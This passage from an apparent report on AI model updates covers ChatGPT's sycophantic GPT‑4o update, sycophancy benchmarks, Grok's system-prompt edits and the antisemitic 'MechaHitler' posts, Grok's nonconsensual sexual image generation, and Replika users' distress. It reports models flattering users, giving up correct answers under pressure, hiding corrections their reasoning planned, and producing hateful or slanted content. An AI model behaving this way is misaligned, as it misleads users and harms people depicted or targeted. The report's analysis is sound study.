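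The participants nonetheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. This supports the explanation of why HH did well in OpenAI's trial, which measured preference and return visits among other things. It also suggests that commercial incentives alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because a provider that removes it may lose some of its appeal.

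Some of the more obvious remedies also failed. Giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm, human one made no significant difference to people's judgments about the dispute. OpenAI could therefore have fixed the gushing style that its testers disliked and still left much of the damage in place. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

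Cheng and colleagues compared replies that approved of the user with replies that disapproved, without a neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. They measured what people intended to do after a single reply or conversation, but did not check whether they later apologised. The experiments concerned an ordinary level of sycophancy in commercial models and did not compare HH with the version before it, so nobody can use these percentages to calculate the April update's effect.

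### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a version that was itself sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March update called GG, and that Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was one of those updates, but it was also better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to give that up. A company can't restore an old version's less sycophantic behaviour without also restoring its weaker coding, because all of a model's abilities and habits depend on the same weights.

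*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead reports that OpenAI reverted to a GPT‑4o version from November 2024. The March version is more likely. OpenAI wrote that it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", and by 27 March 2025 it had already put a version newer than November's into ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The November version was the most recent dated one that software developers could select, which may explain the confusion.

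After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea in a "philosophical or metaphorical sense" but added that no evidence supported the literal claim (CNN, 2025). This was a clear improvement on encouraging a self-declared prophet, but one answer is little evidence of how often the model still flattered people.

In May 2025, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but that their absence was only part of the problem. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the restored version would pass them. His larger worry was that preventing this kind of misbehaviour might be far beyond companies' current abilities. The history of GG gives that worry some support, because OpenAI knew by then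 that the restored model was too flattering but kept it as the default.

GG's faults make it important to separate the harm that people attribute to GPT‑4o in general from the effects of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalised and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. But the trouble began before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. That month Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. He died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. AInauten mentions a man who publicly attributes his psychosis to conversations with ChatGPT in September 2024, seven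 months before the update.

HH may have made some people's delusions worse during the days it was in use, but neither OpenAI's explanations nor the Times investigation attributes a particular injury to it. The Times describes harm that continued through the spring and summer, when people were mostly using versions that OpenAI had chosen to keep. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which would have been a danger even with a less flattering model.

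### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to block an update over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. If this rule had existed in April, the Model Behavior team's objection might have been enough to stop HH. The rule still depends on who weighs the evidence, and OpenAI did not say that testers could veto a launch.

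The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its first explanation had promised users more choice, including several default personalities. That could help people who find praise irritating, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest many users would choose the flattering option and trust it more.

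OpenAI does not commit in either explanation to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. This is a serious omission, since the company had named the new signal as a likely contributor. The closest it came was promising to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would be better than counting immediate reactions, but a person can be satisfied for a long time with an assistant that always agrees with them. New tests may catch the next sycophantic model before launch while training continues to reward sycophancy. OpenAI could reasonably reply that ratings also reveal real failures, and that the problem was giving them too much weight. In the café example, a *w* of 0.4 does no harm. But it is hard to know where the threshold lies in a real model, where many signals interact, and whether the next round of improvements will cross it.

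OpenAI made progress over the following months. In August 2025 it and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, including tests for sycophancy, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). That month OpenAI also replaced GPT‑4o as the default with GPT‑5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. GPT‑4o remained available to some users for most of the time until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT‑5 better than GPT‑4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation.

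The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

### How sycophantic models were in 2026

By 2026, newer models did very well on some of the older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) put questions from one such test, SycophancyEval, to four models, including versions of GPT‑5.4 and Claude, and almost none of the 720 responses were sycophantic. The paper interprets this as a sign that the test had become too easy to reveal differences between current models, and results from longer conversations support this.

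*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) measured what happens when a user refuses to accept a correct answer. The test used 100 questions containing a false assumption and 100 requests for advice containing a stereotype. One question asked how traffic lights work, assuming they detect cars with weight sensors in the road. A second AI model then played a confident but mistaken user and replied to each answer with a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns in total. It chose from 24 tactics, such as emotional appeals and faulty logic.

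A third model rated how firmly each answer supported the correct position. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim or stereotype in its own voice, without conditions. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by the fifth and twenty-fifth turns.

| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
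|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

A few of the collapses on false claims reflect ignorance, since between 2 and 8 per cent of the first answers, depending on the model, did not give the correct position. Ignorance can't explain most of the others, because the model had started with the right answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's model gave in at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the answer left the note out.

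These figures don't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers, because few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns and the researchers gave every model the same minimal system prompt, whereas the companies' own apps use longer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have helped its own score, although a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 of its verdicts. Giving in to an argument is also a different fault from volunteering praise, so the results don't show whether GPT‑5.6 Terra would call a bad business plan genius. A test of one or two turns can miss most of the problem, since GPT‑5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns but did so in a fifth of the longer conversations.

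Newer models are not always less sycophantic than older ones. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used prompts designed to provoke sycophancy and scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored almost the same, at 1.43 and 1.42, but the 2.5 generation between them was markedly more sycophantic. Keough also found that whether a model refused or complied accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in its sycophancy scores. Many safety tests check only for refusals, so a provider relying on them would learn little about how sycophantic its model is.

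## Grok's changed instructions and image tool, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by retraining its model, but Elon Musk's company xAI changed Grok's behaviour several times in 2025 by altering a few lines of its instructions. People often noticed within hours because Grok, which also has an app and a website, posts publicly on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a conversation, and it reads the posts and replies publicly. Many people used it to settle arguments, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. Its answers often contradicted Musk's own views, for instance on immigration and on transgender people.

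The account on X has its own system prompt, so a change to that prompt need not affect people who use the app.

### Sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, X users found an instruction telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was part of Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real and said an employee had added it without asking anyone for approval, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and that Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved at any point.

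An instruction like this changes which sources a model uses in its answer. Suppose a user asks who spreads the most misinformation on X, and a search returns ten articles, six of which name Musk or Trump. The instruction makes Grok discard those six and summarise the other four. If the summary is accurate and links to all four, a user who checks the links will find nothing wrong. People discovered the February change because xAI let users see the prompt and because Grok's replies mentioned the line, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

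xAI used the prompt to fix a different embarrassment at about the same time. Grok 3 had given the opinion that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction to tell anyone who asked such a question that an AI is "not allowed to make that choice", according to Futurism's *Get Grokked*. One sentence was enough for the repair, just as one sentence had been enough for the employee who acted alone.

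### "White genocide" in answers about baseball, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok on X about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that the country's white people are being systematically killed. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), Grok kept returning to the subject for a few hours, whatever people asked it.

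xAI gave its explanation on Thursday night. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on the Wednesday, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X. The company described the new text only as something that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and said that it violated internal policies, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* reported. Whoever made the change had got round xAI's code review, in which a colleague checks an edit before it takes effect. xAI did not name the person.

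A political instruction in a model's prompt can affect an answer about baseball or cats because the model generates each small piece of a reply from all the text before it, including the provider's prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's question. Post-training teaches the model to treat the provider's prompt as instructions that apply throughout the conversation. If an instruction begins "when someone asks about South Africa", the model can usually recognise that a question about baseball doesn't qualify. But if the instruction simply tells it to take a certain position, the model has to infer when to do so. The prompt may also be many times longer than the question, and a forceful line in it can easily influence the reply more than a ten-word question about baseball.

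People can notice this mistake even if the model rarely makes it. If the bot writes 50,000 replies in a morning and the stray subject appears in only 2 per cent of them, that makes 1,000 strange public posts on the same theme. One might pass for a joke or a glitch, but a person who saw ten could guess that somebody had changed the instructions.

Grok also cast doubt that week on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same modification. This explanation is less convincing here than for the South African replies, because an instruction to give a specific response on one political topic would not obviously change Grok's answers about the Holocaust. The added text could have had that effect if it also told Grok to distrust official accounts, but nobody outside xAI can check this without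 the exact wording.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that shows each dated edit. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) calls this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public, but Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024.

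Publication helps outsiders only if the published text is the same as the text that the model receives, and in July it was not.

### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts, July 2025

Musk had grown more dissatisfied with Grok by early summer. Several of its answers had annoyed him and his supporters, including one that said right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In June Musk announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users to suggest "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) noted that some users suggested Holocaust denial.

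On Friday 4 July, Musk said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the published prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes these lines. In one, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. In another, it said that a response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

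At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI released a change to the code that runs before Grok writes anything. On Tuesday Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the bot's replies that evening, by its count 16 hours after the change, and apologised late on Friday.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. The new code had accidentally added "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had retired, to the model's input. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which caused the behaviour. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third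 told it to reply just like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

These lines would do little harm in a thread about gardening, but matching the tone of a thread full of hatred means writing something hateful. The model learned from internet text that a run of extremist posts is usually followed by another. Post-training is supposed to make it refuse, but the line about giving offence encouraged the opposite. The ban on repeating information may have made matters worse, because a reply that can't restate the thread's claims has to add some of its own.

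Grok's replies then became part of the thread. Suppose a thread contains one calm post and one hateful post when somebody tags Grok. If Grok matches the hateful one, two of the three posts are now hateful. If a user replies in the same tone and tags Grok again, three of the four posts are hateful, and following the instruction to reflect the thread's tone is more likely to produce another hateful reply. xAI described much the same effect when it said the lines reinforced leanings that users had already triggered in the thread.

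This also helps explain a pattern CBS News reported. Grok misidentified a person it accused of celebrating deaths in the Texas floods, apparently relying on far-right troll accounts. It admitted the mistake several times and then repeated it, sometimes later in the same conversation. An admission in one reply does not change the weights or the prompt. When somebody tagged the bot again, it worked from the same instructions and a thread that still contained the false claim.

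### How far xAI's account explains the posts

xAI attributed the outbreak to the upstream code and said that this was "independent of the underlying language model", according to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's statement. Many observers suspected the published lines that xAI had added on Sunday instead. Late on Tuesday xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, a non-profit group, pointed out the deletion and suggested that the line may have caused the posts, as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports.

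The timing gives xAI's account some support. The Sunday lines had been public for about 31 hours when the code update took effect, and the worst posts came after the update. The following week xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. No outbreak on the same scale followed, which suggests that the wording alone was not enough to cause one.

But some of the evidence doesn't fit well. On 5 July, before either change, Grok had already written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and linked this to progressive ideology in films. Engadget reports that on 8 July some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, which an instruction to copy the tone of other people's posts doesn't easily explain. How the episode ended doesn't establish the cause, because xAI stopped the bot, removed the old instructions and deleted the Sunday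 line at nearly the same time.

xAI's claim that the language model was not involved is too strong. The instructions did not mention Hitler, so the material must have come from the weights or from posts that the bot read. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, gave both Grok's training and the material it gathers as likely contributors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that language models before November 2022 had produced one case of hate speech after another. Better post-training has made such speech much rarer since then. A model with firmer training might have received the same three lines and still refused.

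Most likely, the Sunday lines made Grok more likely to offend, and the old instructions then made it copy the people who were trying to provoke it. xAI described its ablations only in words. Figures such as the share of hateful replies with and without each line could have shown how much each set of instructions contributed.

Even if xAI is right about the cause, it had presumably used the "deprecated" instructions itself before retiring them, and only their return was accidental. The old line about not being afraid to offend closely resembles the one xAI added on purpose on Sunday. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with the later statement, since a bot instructed to match its users is easy to lead, but it put more of the responsibility on the users.

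### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. Users who asked for its opinion on a disputed subject found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before it answered. No instruction had told it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But because it could identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. The prompt did state that Grok 4 was "built by xAI", and it included tools for searching posts on X. Each of these was harmless alone, but the model combined them in a way that nobody had written down, so a reviewer reading the prompt line by line would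 have found nothing to object to.

Grok 4 also had trouble with the question "What is your surname?" It had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral posts in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Those posts came from the fault of 8 July, a few days earlier, which had involved a different model.

xAI again made the repair in the prompt. Willison gives the new text, which told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. For questions about its own identity, it was to distrust other people's pages and avoid searching. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the Grok 4 prompt that also ordered the model to reject any inappropriate earlier posts by Grok that turned up in its search results.

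xAI also edited the prompt of its bot on X, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collects changes made within one week. An edit on 12 July included the sentence "You never parrot the crap from context", which is nearly the opposite of an instruction to reflect the tone of a thread. Prompt edits like this work quickly, but they leave the tendency in the model's weights, as OpenAI's emergency prompt did with ChatGPT's flattery.

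In November 2025, Grok again favoured its owner, praising Musk extravagantly and suggesting worshipping him instead of Jesus. According to the Daily Dot, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke such answers. Users can do that, and a few examples on X are weak evidence of how Grok answered ordinary questions. But users who wanted to make Grok look ridiculous could have prompted it to praise anyone. If it was easiest to provoke into praising Musk, that would suggest a cause in the model or its prompt.

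### How successive prompts moved Grok's political answers

The New York Times made the most systematic attempt to measure the effects of xAI's edits. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Keeping the questions the same while changing the prompt let the reporters see how much the prompt affected the answers. This kind of reconstruction was much easier because the prompts had been published.

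xAI's edits to Grok's prompt made its answer to one question more definite but less accurate. The question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support, and promised a fix. With the prompt of 6 July, Grok replied that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

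Some of Grok's answers changed within days. On 8 July it described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". Three days later, after new instructions to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite subject of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

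By 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes moved the answers closer to neutral again.

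The overall count is weaker evidence of a shift to the right than it seems. Suppose that 22 answers moved right, 14 moved left and five didn't change. If each of the 36 moves had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The pattern by subject is more convincing, and so are the reversals on questions that Musk had complained about. The leftward moves suggest that a line such as "be politically incorrect" is an imprecise way to steer a model. It doesn't list positions, so its effect on each subject depends on how the model interprets it, and on abortion the result was apparently not what Musk would have wanted.

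The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompts caused most of the slant in the public version. The Decoder calls the slant deliberate. That is the natural reading for the questions that Musk publicly promised to fix, but the leftward shift on social issues is very unlikely to have been intended.

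A reconstruction with an old prompt is only as accurate as the match between the model in the API and the model people were using on X at the time. Reporters who ask a survey question also leave out the thread of posts that the bot normally reads, so the test could measure a political tilt but could not have reproduced the events of 8 July, which depended heavily on what other people had written.

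A change of model can also change political answers, and outsiders then have no old prompt to restore. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared answers about abortion from Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the opening question and to the first message that pressed it to answer. Grok 4.3 was more likely to respond to users who presented themselves as conservatives, and the content of its answers also changed. Grok was the only system in the audit whose answers about gun control mirrored the political identity the user had shown in a conversation about abortion. Outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended any of this or whether it followed from other training decisions.

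### Image editing for everyone on X

In December 2025 xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to a lawsuit that Virginia later filed. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, an Associated Press report republished by KSL, describes how people then used Grok to make realistic sexual images of real people, mostly women, without their consent and posted them on X. It also describes researchers' warnings that some of the images appeared to depict children, and a backlash in many countries by January.

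The changes of May and July had led Grok to bring up subjects unprompted, so a person who asked about baseball could get a conspiracy theory. The image tool changed which requests Grok would agree to. Grok still made images only when someone asked, so people who never made such a request saw no difference in their own conversations.

The usual signs of a bad update were therefore missing. A user who asked for a sexual image and received it had no reason to complain, and would have counted as satisfied in an A/B test. The people harmed were those in the pictures, who might never have used Grok. A rollback also could not undo the harm to them. Deleting a line from a prompt stops the unwanted replies, but existing pictures can keep circulating after xAI restricts the image tool.

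xAI's instructions seem to have mattered here as well. Virginia argues that the published prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed minimal restrictions on sexual content, whereas most major developers had designed their products to refuse such images. An assumption of good intent is reasonable for many requests. A person who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous is usually worried about safety, and a refusal helps nobody. With an image of a real person, however, the requester's intentions don't settle the question, because the person in the picture has not agreed to it. By publishing its prompts after the May incident, xAI had given the states a piece of evidence against itself.

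### How many images

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of similar images on the message board 4chan, cites an estimate that people used Grok to generate 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, in 11 days, or about 11,400 images an hour. The Illinois Attorney General cites a lower rate of about 6,700 an hour, measured over a single day. The New York Times (2026) reported on 22 January that new estimates ran into the millions.

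These figures are similar in scale but don't match exactly, which is unsurprising since they cover different periods and may define "sexualised" differently. The word can include pictures of adults in revealing clothes as well as explicit images, so 3 million is not a count of crimes. The total may also include images of invented people.

The figure for children is probably less certain because it is a small part of the total. If researchers examined 10,000 images and multiplied the results by 300 to reach 3 million, an estimate of 23,000 would depend on about 77 images. Chance alone could move that estimate to between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could move it further. Even 18,000 would be a very large number for a feature that had been open to everyone for only a few weeks.

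### Restrictions in January 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries began or widened investigations. xAI responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. This meant fewer people could misuse the tool and probably made them easier to identify, but the tool still behaved the same way for subscribers. Virginia's lawyers wrote that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". Google went further in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people over a far less harmful fault.

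X also announced changes in January that were meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia calls those statements false, deceptive or misleading because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. If the state is right, xAI had fixed the problem in only some of the places where people could use Grok. The state also alleges that users openly shared prompts that got past the remaining limits and that the companies were slow to respond.

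On 26 January New York's attorney general and 34 other attorneys general called the recent changes insufficient, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026). They asked xAI to explain how it would prevent further images, remove the existing ones and take action against the users responsible. They also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. This would address the default xAI had set for hundreds of millions of photographs without giving the people who posted them a say.

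### The legal cases

California was the first state to act. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says that the practices broke the state's civil laws and that creating or distributing sexual abuse material involving children is a crime.

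Private lawsuits began the same week. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexually explicit images that X users had allegedly made with Grok, as Complex reported. On 23 January lawyers filed a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in a similar position, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from the demand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In March three minors brought another proposed class action over images that Grok had allegedly made from pictures of them.

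xAI argued that the blame lay with the people who made the requests. On 14 July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual abuse material, in breach of its terms of service. It was one of the first such suits by a technology company against a user, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

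People who ask for illegal images are responsible for asking, as the company says, but the provider is also responsible for making those requests easy to fulfil. When thousands of people misuse a tool in the same way within weeks of its release, the provider can prevent more harm by changing the tool than by pursuing each of them. The company's defence would be much weaker for the May incident, when Grok's replies brought up South Africa to users who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as a shortstop.

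Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI, which had become part of Musk's SpaceX. Both states rely on consumer protection law, which lets them focus on how the companies designed and described the product rather than on what each user did with it. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" and pointed to a "spicy mode" the companies had advertised. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways round them, and that it reports offenders to the police. No court had yet tested these claims, and both states drew heavily on investigations by journalists.

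New Mexico followed on Tuesday 1 December with an 83-page complaint against Musk, xAI and SpaceX (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), an Anadolu Agency report whose headline mistakenly says "Mexico" instead of "New Mexico", gives the main allegations. The state alleges the companies failed to enforce age checks, used children's data and photographs from X to train the system, and released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. It wants a permanent injunction, the surrender of profits and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act.

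The warnings could make a big difference to the size of the penalty, because the state has to show that violations were wilful to collect $5,000 for each one. A thousand wilful violations would bring a penalty of $5 million. In January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made with Grok, and that Grok is programmed to obey local laws and refuse illegal requests, according to The Express Tribune.

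## Replacing a model that people were attached to, 2023 to 2026

A deliberate change is harder to judge than a fault like Grok's antisemitic posts when the company considers it an improvement but some users experience it as the loss of a friend. The first case that researchers studied closely involved Replika, a companion app made by Luka. People use companion apps mainly for friendship or romance, not for tasks. Users can customise their Replika's appearance and personality, but Luka controls the software behind every Replika.

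### Replika without erotic role-play, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka did this worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

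Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and some took the new reply as a rejection. They wrote about their heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users of the free version, which had never included the feature, also said their companion's personality had changed. On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to their original Replika. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard University).

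### How the researchers measured the loss

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023. They used one language model to label each post positive, negative or neutral, and another to identify its main emotion. Before the removal, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. It also fell after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the rise was not just the usual complaints about new versions.

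Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Posts containing the word "refund" increased from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in Replika and 40 to losing it altogether, but 35 did not explicitly express sadness. The software's labels are therefore rough. Posts on a forum can also become more negative overall because unhappy people post more often and contented people stay quiet.

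To test cause and effect, the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them, and others imagined one that changed nothing. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the old version. Participants rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
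|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option to return made the cold update less painful but did not remove most of the harm. It also made people more uneasy about an update that had changed nothing, possibly because they suspected a hidden difference. In another experiment, with 302 users, improving only the companion's understanding of language raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. When the improvement also let the companion love 600 other people at once, mourning reached 40.

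These were imagined updates, and people often predict their own feelings badly. But the results fit earlier research cited in the paper, which found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by their morals and personality than by their memories. That would explain why it doesn't help much when a provider lets a new model continue a user's old conversations, since the new model's manner is still different.

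In a larger study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, De Freitas and other researchers compared 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika, and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT after OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent of the Replika posts and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health. The study also included seven surveys with 1,452 participants, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

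The 13 per cent starting point for Replika is surprisingly low, because in the earlier paper about a quarter of posts were negative before the update. The later share was near 38 per cent in both papers. Both studies found a large increase, but its size evidently depends on how the researchers select and label posts.

The pattern extends beyond these two companies. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) tracked Reddit forums through 19 disruptions to AI companions and measured expressions of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thinking, loneliness and grief. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thinking and grief rose immediately, and several of these reactions were worse when the company gave people little help with the transition.

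### GPT‑5 replaces everything, August 2025

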